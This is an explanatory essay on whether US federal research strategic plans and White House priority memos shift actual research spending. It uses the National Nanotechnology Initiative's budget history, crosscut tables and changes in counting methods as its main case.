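# Do government research plans change what governments spend on research?

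## How is a federal research plan connected to the budget?

The United States government spends about $200 billion a year on research and development, and no single ministry divides that money among subjects. Five agencies accounted for about 92 percent of the research money in the President's request for fiscal 2026: the Department of Defense, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Department of Energy, NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF). Each builds its research budget around its own mission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). The White House also publishes strategic plans, which set research goals for several agencies at once, usually without assigning money to them. Successive administrations have issued such plans for subjects including nanotechnology, climate research and artificial intelligence.

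People who want public money for a field often start by trying to get it named in a federal research plan, and scientific societies read each new plan for mentions of their members' work. After the White House released its yearly list of research priorities in September 2025, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies highlighted the items that mattered to its researchers (FABBS, *White House Issues FY27 Science and Technology Priorities*, 2025). The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society presented the list to its members as a forecast of what agencies would invest in (HFES, *Policy Update*, 2025). Lobbying for a mention in a plan makes sense if that forecast is accurate, but otherwise the effort belongs at another point in the process.

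A plan enters the budget as advice. Seven more steps lie between it and a grant to a laboratory. Different people control those steps, and none of them has to fund a subject because a plan names it. Nanotechnology, the control of matter at the scale of billionths of a meter, is a good example to follow through the steps because its plan should influence spending if any research plan does. The field has its own law, a plan that Congress requires, and a multi-agency program, the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), that dates from the fiscal 2001 budget.

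### The plan and the yearly memo

The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) writes most of the plans. President Clinton created it in 1993 with *Executive Order 12881*. The President chairs it, and its members include the heads of the main research agencies and the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the President's budget. The order requires agencies to share their research budget requests with the council. The council may send OMB recommendations about the requests, but the order gives it no power to change them.

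The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), a small White House staff, manages the council. OSTP also helps OMB review research budgets, but its role in funding is advisory by statute and it controls no research money (Evans, Matthews and colleagues, 2021, *U.S. Federal Scientific Research and Development*).

Congress went further for nanotechnology. The 2003 law, codified in the U.S. Code's *Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2018), directs the council to set goals, update a strategic plan every five years and "propose a coordinated interagency budget" to OMB. Because this is only a proposal, OMB has no duty to accept it, nor do the agencies have to build their budgets from it.

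The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal programs for Congress. Its report *Nanotechnology* (2008) states that the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) is not a research program and has "no funding or authority to dictate the nanotechnology research agenda" of the agencies that take part. The NNI also cannot ensure that there is enough money to reach its goals, because the agencies develop and pay for their own agendas. GAO found the same limits on the working group that coordinates research into nanotechnology's health and environmental risks.

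The annual priorities memo is tied more closely to the budget because OMB signs it. The heads of OMB and OSTP send it to agencies, usually in August, to tell them what to favor in the budget requests they are drafting. The latest memo, from July 21, 2026, covers fiscal 2028, which begins on October 1, 2027. The White House issued it as an annex to a broader plan, *Science: A New Golden Age*, and its *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) presents the memo as the means of carrying out that plan's recommendations. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which Congress requires by law, also distinguishes the memo, which sets budget priorities, from the strategy, which gives guidance on organizing research.

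Even so, the memo, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), only sets out priorities "for agencies to consider, as appropriate", with no sums attached. Kratsios and Vought ask agencies to favor the physical sciences and engineering "within budget guidance levels", meaning inside totals that OMB sets separately, and to support national missions with whatever resources are available.

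The memo requires an agency that wants to expand late-stage development substantially to justify why industry would not do the work unaided. An agency that wants to cut scientific infrastructure deeply must justify that too. The only new deadline gives each agency with at least $3 billion in research funds 90 days to submit an action plan on how it gives out money, for instance through longer grants or prizes. The memo expressly excludes budget matters from these plans, so an agency can owe the White House a detailed account of how it will run its grant competitions and still decide for itself how much to spend on a subject the memo names.

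The list also changes from year to year. The White House (2025) asked agencies to emphasize research on understanding and controlling AI systems, but the 2026 memo contains no such item. The 2026 memo also has no heading for nanotechnology, though it has headings for semiconductors and advanced materials. Descriptions of research fields adapt to the memos' current vocabulary. The *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), the National Science and Technology Council's latest yearly report on the initiative, presents nanotechnology as fundamental to American leadership in "critical and emerging technologies", a heading from the 2025 memo.

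### From agency proposal to President's request

Agency heads and their budget staff make the first decisions about specific amounts of money. They start planning up to two years before the fiscal year, well before the memo reaches them. They weigh its priorities against their legal missions, the grants they have already promised and the cost of running telescopes, ships and laboratories. Only some of the priorities end up with a stated amount. In the overview of its fiscal 2027 request, the National Science Foundation put $100 million toward an energy and water initiative. It also pledged support for the Genesis Mission, the administration's program to speed up research with AI, but gave no separate total for it.

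OMB then reviews the proposals and can revise them. Officials call the negotiations that follow "passbacks". This is the decisive step within the executive branch because OMB is the first body that can overrule an agency on funding. OMB presumably gives more weight to a priority its own director has signed than to one that appears only in a strategic plan. Outsiders can seldom check this because agencies do not publish their early drafts. A reader of the finished budget cannot tell whether an agency asked for more and was refused or never asked.

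The outcome is the President's request to Congress, and the fiscal 2026 request shows how little a plan protects funding. It put NSF's nanotechnology research at $131.1 million, down from an estimated $403.9 million the year before, even though the law, the strategic plan and the coordinating council were all still in place. That cut of about two-thirds was somewhat deeper than the 55 percent cut the President proposed for the foundation's research as a whole.

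### Congress

The president's budget request does not bind Congress, which divides the money among twelve appropriations bills. A separate subcommittee in each chamber writes each bill, and nine of the bills contain most federal research funding. NSF, NASA and the Commerce Department's standards laboratories share a bill with the Justice Department. The Energy Department's research competes with water projects for money in another bill, and NIH shares a bill with the departments of Labor and Education. The six organizations that account for nearly 98 percent of the 2026 nanotechnology request get their money mainly through four bills.

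No subcommittee, then, votes on nanotechnology as a whole. If members want more of it at NSF, the money has to come from something else in the same bill, such as law enforcement or the space program. They cannot take it from nanotechnology at NIH, however strong the scientific case. Evans and colleagues add that federal research has stayed near 12 percent of discretionary spending (the part of the budget that Congress sets each year) for some forty years, under presidents and Congresses of both parties. No rule fixes that share, but its stability suggests that a newly favored subject mostly competes for part of a total that plans have not changed much.

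For fiscal 2026 Congress gave NSF $8.8 billion, 124 percent more than the President had requested and 3 percent less than the year before. It also gave the other four large research agencies more than he requested. Evans and colleagues report that Congress also largely ignored the cuts President Trump proposed in his first term. When the President and Congress disagree, the priorities added to or dropped from a request may be a very poor guide to spending.

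Each stage produces its own number, so people can quote four quite different figures for the same subject. NSF's nanotechnology research provides an example of each.

| Figure | Who sets it | Nanotechnology at NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization: what a law permits | Congress, in a law about the program | $476 million for fiscal 2008 |
| Request: what the President asks for | The President, through OMB | $131.1 million for fiscal 2026 |
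| Appropriation: what Congress provides | Congress, in the yearly spending bills | No separate sum; $8.8 billion for the whole foundation in fiscal 2026 |
| Actual: what was finally available | The agency reports it afterwards | $453.0 million for fiscal 2024 |

An authorization does not provide money. It is easy to mistake for funding because the sums can be large and the law containing it is often named after the subject. The 2003 nanotechnology law authorized amounts only for fiscal 2005 through 2008, but NSF was still spending on the field sixteen years later, using general appropriations.

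Actual research funding can also differ from what Congress appropriates. Congress held research funding for fiscal 2025 at the previous year's level, yet the administration's estimate for that year was 5 percent below the 2024 actual. The Congressional Research Service could not establish the cause but listed several possible causes, including money left over from earlier years and transfers out of research. In a clearer case of diversion, the administration reportedly used $8 billion of defense research money to pay military personnel during the lapse in appropriations in the autumn of 2025.

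### Inside the agency

Once a bill becomes law, the agency again chooses which subjects to fund. Congress gives NSF its money in a few broad accounts, and the foundation divides the main research account among fields. Sometimes a set-aside reserves a share for a named purpose, but otherwise managers have some room to favor a subject. To depart from its original budget, even by fairly small amounts, an agency needs approval from OMB and from the relevant subcommittees in both chambers. When a plan comes out in the middle of a fiscal year, the current budget is therefore already hard to change, and the agency is well into negotiating the next one.

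The last decision is which individual grants to fund. At NSF, outside scientists review the proposals, and program officers, the agency staff who run each funding program, recommend which ones to support. They can choose only among the projects that researchers send in. Kratsios and Vought want these officers to have "genuine discretion to define technical problems", and they propose "golden tickets" that would let a single reviewer rescue an unconventional proposal. Both ideas would give more of the choice of subject to program officers and reviewers, who are far removed from the writing of any strategic plan.

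The White House can also act directly at this step. DOGE, the cost-cutting operation that the Trump administration set up in 2025, initiated terminations of NSF grants, and the White House flagged awards to cut, according to FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026). A strategic plan gives officials no means of intervening in particular awards.

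### Counting the result

A crosscut brings these separate choices together in a table of what each agency reports spending on one subject. It is not a fund, and nobody can draw money from it. The agencies decide which of their projects count as nanotechnology and report the amounts to OMB during the yearly budget process. The NSTC then publishes the table. By law this report is due when the President's budget goes to Congress. The fiscal 2026 report came out in April 2026, eleven months after the request, when Congress had already rejected NSF's share of it.

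The council defines the total as the sum of what the participating agencies allocate. "Each agency determines its budget for programs supporting nanotechnology R&D," it explains, in coordination with OMB, OSTP and Congress. A single line in the table can also combine many decisions. The defense figure, for example, includes the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and several other offices, each with its own priorities.

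Within the crosscut, agencies sort their spending into program component areas, which the law defines as major subjects under which the program groups related projects. The program had seven areas in 2008 and now has five: foundational research, applications, infrastructure, education and responsible development. Of NSF's $453.0 million in 2024, $295.2 million fell under foundational research and $13.5 million under responsible development.

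The plan most directly affects how spending is sorted into program component areas. Congress told the council to make the areas reflect the program's goals, and each of the current five areas corresponds to one of the five goals. The National Nanotechnology Initiative was already reporting by component area in its supplement to the 2007 budget, a little over a year after its December 2004 strategic plan. A plan can thus change how spending is categorized without changing what any laboratory receives. The reported total can also change when an agency changes what it counts. NASA's figures in the 2026 report include nanotechnology work in its science directorate that the agency had left out in earlier years, so part of any rise in NASA's line reflects a wider count.

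## How can we tell whether a plan moved money?

The total in a crosscut table can rise for four reasons, and the table doesn't show which. Congress or an agency may have added money for the subject. An agency may have redirected money from other research. Officials may have relabelled existing projects, as NASA did when it widened its count of nanotechnology work. Or spending on the subject may have grown just as it would have without a plan. The plan may have moved money in the first two cases, though something else could have caused the change, but it didn't in the last two.

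### An invented example

Suppose the White House publishes a plan for some field, and over the next four years the field's crosscut rises from $400 million to $600 million. Over the same period, the agencies' total research spending grows by 10 percent from $4 billion a year. If the field had only kept pace, it would have gained $40 million. According to the project lists, another $50 million of the rise is research that the agencies were already funding under other headings. Subtracting both sums from the $200 million rise leaves $110 million to explain.

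With the relabelled projects counted in their original fields, the field now receives $550 million and all other research $3.85 billion, out of a new total of $4.4 billion. If other research had also grown by 10 percent, it would have received $3.96 billion, which is $110 million more than it did. The field's unexplained $110 million rise therefore came entirely from other fields. For it to be added money, the agencies' combined research budget would have had to reach $4.51 billion.

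A researcher in the favored field may not care whether a plan's money is new or redirected from other fields, since it buys the same experiments either way. The difference matters a great deal to researchers in the fields that lost out and to anyone who claims that the plan enlarged American science. Redirection is the more likely outcome, given how little research's share of discretionary spending has changed over forty years.

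The arithmetic is easy with figures for relabelling and background growth, but no published table contains them. They have to come from three kinds of record, each with its own weaknesses.

### What the records can show

Crosscuts are the obvious place to start because they cover many agencies and often go back many years. Their main weakness is that agencies choose what to count. *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, examined the figures for the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research and whose crosscut includes AI. Neither the program's coordinating office nor its interagency subcommittee checked what agencies reported, and the council found "enormous variability" in what they included. It judged the National Science Foundation's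 figure reasonably accurate but thought the $4.3 billion total far too high, largely because agencies had counted computers bought for research in other fields.

Besides arriving late, crosscut figures can be missing when the budget comes out. The fiscal 2018 budget largely omitted funding levels for nanotechnology, computing and several other multi-agency programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development Funding* for that year.

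Appropriation lines are much firmer evidence. A line in a spending bill sets a legal amount for a stated purpose, and anyone can compare it with last year's. If Congress creates one for a subject after a plan appears, the money is unlikely to be relabelled. But most research, like NSF's nanotechnology work, has no line of its own. The exceptions are in areas such as defense, energy, health and the environment, according to *Statistical Definition of Development Clarified* (2021) from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the federal office that compiles research spending figures. This makes it hard to follow a subject through the spending bills. The think tank SCSP (2024) had this problem when it tried to trace five years of federal AI research money. It blamed the lack of standardized and timely reporting, made worse by irregular appropriations, and relied partly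 on agencies' budget requests instead.

Portfolio analysis, which means reading individual grants and reclassifying them, is the only one of these methods that can detect relabelling directly. For *Designing a Digital Future*, an expert at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research organization, read the abstracts of the 100 largest awards in the computing total that NIH had reported for 2009. These awards came to $575 million, about half of the total. Of the 95 with abstracts, 77 appeared to contain no information technology research, and they received 86 percent of the money. Only four awards, with 2 percent of the money, clearly contributed to the field. Even without one award of $250 million, more than three-quarters of the money went to projects that appeared to contain no computing research. Many of the projects probably used computers to do biology, which is valuable but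 is not computing research.

This was one expert's reading of short abstracts for only the biggest awards at one agency. The council thought similar confusion was likely at other agencies but could not check, because they did not publish their projects in enough detail. Auditors have since read individual projects to test claims about nanotechnology safety spending, and researchers have read a sample of National Science Foundation AI grants.

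Portfolio analysis also depends on the words scientists choose. A study in *The BMJ* compared 1,967 pairs of abstracts for the same NIH grants in 2024 and 2025, according to BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* (2025). Words that had become politically sensitive, such as "gender" and "racism", disappeared at ten times the rate of other words. The study is observational, but because each pair describes one grant, much of the change is probably in the wording. The news outlet Grist found that National Science Foundation grants mentioning "climate change" fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, while "extreme weather" became more common. The fall reflects both fewer awards and applicants relabelling their work. Relabelling could also inflate a favored subject. If a plan makes "nanoscale" fashionable, chemists have a reason to put the word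 in their abstracts, and a keyword search will show growth even where the research itself hasn't changed.

### When the count changes and the research does not

If an agency overstates its spending on a subject by the same proportion every year, its figures still give a usable trend. The trend becomes unreliable when the agency changes how it counts, as NIH did in 2008.

Until then, each NIH institute had sorted its own projects into research categories, often by its own rules. At Congress's request, NIH replaced these methods with one computerized system that searches project descriptions for weighted terms NIH scientists chose for each category. NIH then published its fiscal 2007 spending on the same research under both the old and new methods.

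| Category | Old method, fiscal 2007 ($ million) | New method, fiscal 2007 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 215 | 257 |
| Networking and information technology | 507 | 959 |
| Biotechnology | 9,814 | 5,344 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 645 | 411 |
| Climate change | 47 | 4 |
| Cancer | 5,643 | 5,549 |

These figures come from NIH's *Estimates of Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2009), which adds that the agency calculates category totals from projects it has already funded, rather than budgeting by category. On paper, computing spending nearly doubled and spending on Alzheimer's research fell by more than a third. Cancer spending hardly changed, perhaps because it is easier to agree on what counts as cancer research.

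Reported funding can also change because the method of counting it changed. NIH's *Reasons Funding Levels Might Change* gives the example of a genetics project with three aims, two involving stem cells and one involving a biotechnology. Under the old approach, an institute might have counted all of its cost as genetics, 66 percent as stem cell research and 33 percent as biotechnology. The new system counts all of it as genetics, all of it as stem cell research and none of it as biotechnology. The new rules were more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. The new system produced the list of computing awards that mostly contained no computing research.

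NIH's new method also raised the reported nanotechnology total across agencies. The National Nanotechnology Initiative reported that NIH's nanotechnology spending rose from $215 million in 2007 to $305 million in 2008, and that the total for all agencies rose from $1,425 million to $1,554 million. NIH reported its 2007 spending under both methods, and the new one added $42 million, about a third of the whole program's apparent increase. If the new method is used for both years, the program's growth drops from 9 percent to about 6 percent. According to a footnote to the initiative's table, the change does not necessarily reflect more money or different research, but anyone who copies only the totals will miss this.

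NIH has kept revising its methods. In 2025 it moved its women's health category to the automated system and removed the old figures from its public page because they were not comparable with the new ones. NIH (2025) stressed that actual funding had not changed. In 2026 it changed its reporting again to reduce double counting, and NIH (2026) warns that some of the apparent falls in fiscal 2025 reflect only the new method. It recalculated fiscal 2023 and 2024 for every category that the change shifted by 2 percent or more, so readers can compare those years with fiscal 2025 on the same basis.

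OMB produced a much larger artificial change in the total for all federal research. In July 2016 it told agencies that "development" no longer included late-stage work on products about to enter production or upgrades to weapons already in service. President Trump's fiscal 2018 budget, released in May 2017, was the first to use the narrower definition, but OMB did not revise the figures for earlier years. The request therefore appeared to cut research and development by 20.6 percent from its 2016 level, to $117.7 billion. The Congressional Research Service added back $33.5 billion that the budget still requested for the Defense Department and NASA but no longer counted as research and development. Under the old definition, the request was 2.0 percent above the 2016 level before inflation and 1.9 percent below it after inflation.

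Changing the definition of the total also distorts each field's share. Federal research and development in fiscal 2017 came to $155.0 billion on the old definition and $125.3 billion on the new one. A field with $1.5 billion had 0.97 percent of the old total and has 1.20 percent of the new, so its share rises by almost a quarter with no increase in funding. NCSES has published totals on the narrower definition back to fiscal 2000, which anyone calculating shares over a long period can use to avoid this distortion.

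### The trend, the share and the comparison

Once the definitions are stable, the next step is to check how fast the field's funding was growing before the plan. If the invented crosscut had grown from $270 million to $400 million in the four years before the plan, the same pace would have taken it to about $593 million without the plan. That earlier trend would account for all of the $110 million by which the field outgrew the general budget, and without the relabelled projects the field would have fallen behind the trend.

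Neither baseline is obviously right. Few fields can grow by almost half every four years for long, so a projected trend may overestimate what spending would have been without the plan. The earlier growth may also have included relabelling. Agencies usually know what a plan will contain well before it is published, because their own officials help write it, so some of the money may arrive early. It is safer to start the comparison several years before drafting began and to report the result against both baselines. The evidence is weak if the plan looks effective against only one of them.

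The field's share of research spending matters because total spending can jump for reasons unrelated to any one field. On the old definition, federal spending on research and research facilities rose from $144.4 billion in fiscal 2008 to $164.3 billion in 2009, the year of the economic stimulus law, then fell to $149.0 billion in 2010. Judged by dollars alone, many plans published in 2008 would have looked successful after one year and disappointing after two. In the invented example, the field's share of its agencies' research rises from 10 percent to 12.5 percent on a constant definition, which is a real gain in priority. Based on the published crosscut, the later share would be 13.6 percent.

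A comparison field helps separate the plan's effect from everything else that affected research funding at the time. The best choice is a field that the same agencies fund, that was growing at a similar rate before the plan, and that no plan named. But if the favored field took money from the comparison field, the growth in the gap between them overstates the favored field's gain. For example, if the favored field gains $110 million and $30 million of that comes from the comparison field, the gap widens by $140 million. Comparing unrelated agencies avoids this problem, but their budgets differ in many other ways.

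Reading the projects themselves is still the best check on all of these calculations. This is slow, which is probably why it is rarely done, but even a random sample of a few hundred grants can show whether a rise in spending consists of new work.

### Plans that follow the money

None of these checks solves the hardest problem, which is that plans often name fields that are already growing. A scientific advance excites researchers, agencies and members of Congress at about the same time. The agencies fund more of the work, and the White House writes a plan for it. Spending rises after the plan, perhaps faster than before and faster than in comparable fields, but the same enthusiasm produced both the plan and the increase.

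A plan written by an interagency group can accurately forecast spending without having caused it. *Designing a Digital Future* reports that program managers made up most of the computing program's working groups, that many were volunteers, and that they typically lacked the seniority to commit their agencies to anything. Program managers know what their agencies are funding and what will probably come next, so a plan that relies on them will tend to describe work already under way.

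To establish cause, a researcher needs something that changes priorities for reasons unrelated to scientific promise. Godefroy (2018), in *The Birth of the Congressional Clinic*, used elections. The House appropriations subcommittee that drafts NIH's budget changes membership every two years, and each new set of members represents districts with a different pattern of disease. Godefroy compared those changes with changes in NIH project grants from 1985 to 2002. When the life-years lost to a disease in the subcommittee's districts were 1 percent higher, research funds for that disease were 0.8 to 1.1 percent higher. Other committees had no consistent effect, though the House majority seemed to have some. The method works as long as the diseases common in members' districts are not also the scientifically promising ones, and there is no obvious reason they would be.

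The effect of lobbying is harder to isolate. Hegde and Sampat's *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* studied 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008 and found that lobbying by patient groups was associated with mentions of their diseases in the reports that accompany spending bills. These mentions do not bind NIH, but the agency appeared to respond by inviting proposals on the named diseases. NYU Stern, Hegde's business school, puts the overall effect of lobbying and mentions at 3 to 15 percent of NIH's new spending on rare diseases. The study also found that lobbying won more political support when it coincided with scientific advances or rising deaths. NIH might have spent more in those circumstances even without lobbying, so the cause remains somewhat uncertain.

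Even so, the estimate is useful for judging claims about plans. A strategic plan has less force than a request from the committee that writes an agency's budget. If such requests and the lobbying behind them shift at most 15 percent of new money in one area of medicine, a claim that a plan alone raised a field's funding by half needs very strong evidence.

Published priority lists have attracted less study. Ge and Cheng, two political scientists, compared diseases that the World Health Organization had named as priorities with other diseases, before and after the naming. Their results suggest that the list may have increased research investment in ignored diseases while discouraging clinical trials on them. They argue that listing a disease compensates for missing information about market demand. A White House plan works differently because it is addressed to agencies that already know the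 field. More generally, Cabral, Gardenghi and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Innovation Across the Racial Divide*, describe systematic evidence on how NIH and drug industry funds are allocated as limited.

The effect of American strategic plans on spending is hard to measure. A plan usually reaches all the agencies at once, leaving no comparison group, and a field gets its first plan when interest in it is high, so spending might have risen anyway. Scheduled updates are a little better to study, because the nanotechnology law sets them at five-year intervals regardless of the state of the science, but an update may change too little to affect the budget noticeably. The annual priorities memo is more promising. If the White House dropped a subject from the memo while scientists were still keen on it, a study could separate the effect of official priority from that of scientific enthusiasm.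 The study would still have to account for changes of president, which can alter the memo and the budget together.

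## Did the nanotechnology initiative bring new money to its field?

Federal agencies reported spending $270 million on nanotechnology in fiscal 2000, the year before the National Nanotechnology Initiative began, and $1,554 million in 2008. Much of that increase probably paid for work that would not otherwise have happened. But program officials acknowledged early on that some of it was research the agencies were already funding, and the later growth came more from medicine and changes in counting than from any plan.

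### How the initiative began

In November 1996 staff from several research agencies began meeting to compare their plans for work at the nanoscale. The National Science and Technology Council made them an official working group in September 1998, and by August 1999 they had drafted a plan for a national initiative, according to the National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002), a review of the program by outside scientists.

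Unlike most strategic plans, the nanotechnology plan requested a specific sum. Mihail Roco, the National Science Foundation official who later chaired the initiative's interagency subcommittee, recalls in an agency retrospective that the group prepared its proposal for a White House competition to choose a new national research program. Thomas Kalil, an economic adviser to President Clinton, helped organize the competition. In 1999, OMB, the White House science office and the President's outside science advisers approved the first year's investment.

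Kalil and NSF both already had reasons to want such a program. Kalil told the journalist Jeff Karoub that he had been looking for ways to increase support for the physical sciences and engineering, and that interest in nanotechnology was growing among agencies and researchers. Gallo (2009) traces NSF's part in the initiative to its strategy, since a weak start in 1950, of arguing that basic science leads to public benefits and building a constituency by paying for research facilities.

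Clinton announced the initiative on January 21, 2000. His budget asked Congress to raise nanotechnology funding from $270 million to $495 million, according to *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by Kalil and Neal Lane, Clinton's science adviser. Agencies received $464 million, an increase of 72 percent, compared with 6 percent the year before. Lane signed the initiative's implementation plan in July 2000, about six months after Clinton asked for the money.

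### Twenty-five years of totals

The table gives the reported total and the amounts for the four largest agencies, in millions of dollars. The figures for 1999 and 2000 come from the National Research Council, those for 2001 to 2008 from the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Funding* page, and those for 2009 to 2015 from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015). The figures for 2023 come from the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* (2024), and the rest from the same council's 2026 supplement.

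| Fiscal year | Total | NSF | Defense | Energy | NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 255 | 85 | 70 | 58 | 21 |
| 2000 | 270 | 97 | 70 | 58 | 32 |
| 2001 | 464 | 150 | 125 | 88 | 40 |
| 2002 | 697 | 204 | 224 | 89 | 59 |
| 2003 | 760 | 221 | 220 | 134 | 78 |
| 2004 | 989 | 256 | 291 | 202 | 106 |
| 2005 | 1,200 | 335 | 352 | 208 | 165 |
| 2006 | 1,351 | 360 | 424 | 231 | 192 |
| 2007 | 1,425 | 389 | 450 | 236 | 215 |
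| 2008 | 1,554 | 409 | 460 | 245 | 305 |
| 2009 | 1,702 | 409 | 459 | 333 | 343 |
| 2010 | 1,913 | 429 | 440 | 374 | 457 |
| 2011 | 1,847 | 485 | 425 | 346 | 409 |
| 2012 | 1,857 | 466 | 426 | 314 | 456 |
| 2013 | 1,550 | 421 | 170 | 314 | 459 |
| 2014 | 1,574 | 465 | 190 | 309 | 410 |
| 2015 (estimate) | 1,488 | 413 | 142 | 330 | 411 |
| 2023 | 2,162 | 478 | 270 | 441 | 855 |
| 2024 | 2,248 | 453 | 374 | 470 | 765 |
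| 2025 (estimate) | 2,122 | 404 | 361 | 448 | 762 |
| 2026 (request) | 1,449 | 131 | 394 | 368 | 459 |

The 2009 row excludes $511 million from that year's economic stimulus law, $293 million of which went to the Energy Department. The President's request for 2020, which falls between the 2015 and 2023 rows, was still only a little over $1.4 billion, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

### The jump in fiscal 2002

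The initiative's early funding grew fastest in its first two years, fiscal 2001 and 2002. President Bush's first budget requested $485 million for 2002, but the National Research Council reports that Congress approved an estimated $604.9 million, about $140 million more than in 2001. Some members of the interagency subcommittee told the council's reviewers that 25 to 30 percent of this increase came from the "reclassification or reallocation of existing agency research expenditures".

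That works out at $35 million to $42 million, but the phrase covers both relabelled and redirected money. The officials gave one figure for the two, and the reviewers published no breakdown by agency and no explanation of how it was reached. Relabelling was easy because OMB's definition covered work at roughly 1 to 100 nanometers and also the building of nanoscale structures into larger materials and systems, so a good deal of existing chemistry, materials science and electronics could qualify.

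The estimate also covers only part of the rise. Agencies later reported $697 million for 2002, $92 million more than the figure the officials were discussing. The Defense Department exceeded its estimate by $44 million, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, exceeded its own by $39 million. NIST's reported spending therefore more than doubled from 2001, then fell by $13 million in 2003. Congress had passed most of the year's spending bills by December 2001, so the extra $92 million probably came mainly from what agencies later chose to fund or to count.

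The full increase from 2001 to 2002 was therefore $233 million. If the officials were right about the first $140 million and all of the later $92 million was new to the field, existing research made up about 15 percent of the increase. If none of the $92 million was new, that share could be as much as 58 percent. I know of no published record that narrows this range, and even the lower end assumes that the officials had an accurate view of other people's budgets.

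The evidence of new money is weaker for the next year. The President's 2003 budget proposed $709.9 million, an increase of $105 million, but officials told the reviewers that only the increases at NSF and NIH included new funding. Those two agencies accounted for $24 million of the rise, so at least three-quarters of it, including $48 million at the Energy Department, would have come from money that agencies already had.

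Congress seems to have backed nanotechnology research without much regard to the plan. In the report on its 2002 spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee expressed strong support for the initiative and asked the White House to update the implementation plan, which had not been significantly revised since 1999. By then, reported spending had risen from $255 million a year to $464 million.

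### Nanotechnology and its agencies' budgets

Research budgets were growing quickly in these years, so nanotechnology would have gained something without an initiative. The extreme case is NIH, whose budget Congress doubled between fiscal 1998 and 2003, to about $27 billion. NIH's budget grew by about half from 2000 to 2003. At that rate its nanotechnology research would have grown from $32 million to just under $50 million, but NIH reported $78 million. Its nanotechnology spending more than doubled in the next two years, to $165 million, while its whole budget barely rose. Most of that gain must therefore have been existing money that was redirected or relabelled.

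At NSF the gain in priority was larger and easier to see. The foundation's budget rose from about $3.9 billion in 2000 to $6.1 billion in 2008, and nanotechnology's share of it rose from 2.5 percent to 6.7 percent. Nanotechnology received about one-seventh of the increase, so other fields could also grow, though more slowly than they might have. This may be why the initiative met so little resistance from other scientists.

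Defense research spending nearly doubled between 2001 and 2008, and the Defense Department's reported nanotechnology spending almost quadrupled. Part of the nanotechnology money came from earmarks, which are funds that members of Congress direct to particular projects. The Congressional Research Service lists about $76 million in earmarks in 2006, $63 million in 2007 and $117 million in 2009, when they made up a quarter of the department's nanotechnology total. The White House described many of them as "outside the NNI plan". The earmarks may well have added money to the field, but they can't be credited to the plan.

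The best physical evidence of new activity is at the Energy Department, which set up five nanoscale research centers at its national laboratories, where outside scientists can use the equipment. Relabelling old grants could not have created these centers. Still, officials had said that the department's 2003 increase contained no new funding, so the department probably paid for some of this work by giving up other research.

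### What the 2003 act did

The field's reported funding had nearly tripled by late 2003, when Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. The House approved the act 405 to 19, and the Senate approved it unanimously. The act gave the coordinating office a legal basis and required outside reviews. It also called for a new strategic plan every three years, which Congress later extended to five years.

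The act also authorized $3.679 billion for fiscal 2005 through 2008, but only for NSF, NIST, NASA, the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency. It set no amounts for the Defense Department or NIH, which together spent about 40 percent of the initiative's money in 2003. If the authorization raised spending, nanotechnology funding should have grown more at the five agencies it covered than at the two it left out.

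From 2004 to 2007, before NIH changed its counting method, combined nanotechnology spending rose by 26 percent at the five agencies for which the act authorized funding and by 68 percent at the Defense Department and NIH. Without the 2007 defense earmarks, the increase at the Defense Department and NIH was still 52 percent. Over the four years the act covered, the five agencies reported spending about $2.9 billion, or 79 percent of what Congress had authorized. The act may have kept their spending from growing even more slowly, but it clearly did not determine how much they spent.

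Even the act's specific instructions brought in little new money. The act ordered one center to study nanotechnology's effects on society and another to study manufacturing. The White House council considered both orders met by networks of university centers that NSF set up with its own funds, mostly through its general program for nanoscale research centers. The agencies also fund the coordinating office, contributing $3.0 million in 2013.

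The authorizations expired after 2008. The House had voted 407 to 6 that year to renew the act, but the Senate did not take up the bill, and several later attempts also failed. Spending nevertheless kept rising until 2010.

### After the peak

The initiative's reported spending fell by $307 million in 2013. The Defense Department accounted for $256 million of the drop, which cut its own figure by 60 percent. That year's across-the-board budget cuts reduced defense spending by less than a tenth, so the department must have either ended much of its nanotechnology research or stopped counting it. Either way, one agency's decision reversed several years of apparent growth in the initiative.

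The total later passed its old peak, reaching $2,248 million in 2024. That was 18 percent more than in 2010, but prices had risen by more than a third, so the money bought less research.

NIH accounted for about two-thirds of the growth between 2015 and 2023. Its reported nanotechnology spending doubled to $855 million, which the National Science and Technology Council attributes to nanotechnology-based diagnostics and treatments that "successfully compete for funding". In other words, medical researchers proposed more projects that used nanoscale materials, reviewers liked them, and NIH counted them as nanotechnology afterwards. The research did grow, but it could have done so without anyone consulting a nanotechnology plan.

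The pandemic had an even larger effect. Between 2020 and 2022, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, the federal agency that pays for emergency medical products, spent almost $5 billion in supplemental funds that the council classes as nanotechnology. The yearly totals leave this money out, but the initiative's cumulative total appears to include it. That total rose from almost $29 billion, including the 2020 request, to over $45 billion, including the 2025 request. Five more years at about $2.2 billion a year would have added only $11 billion.

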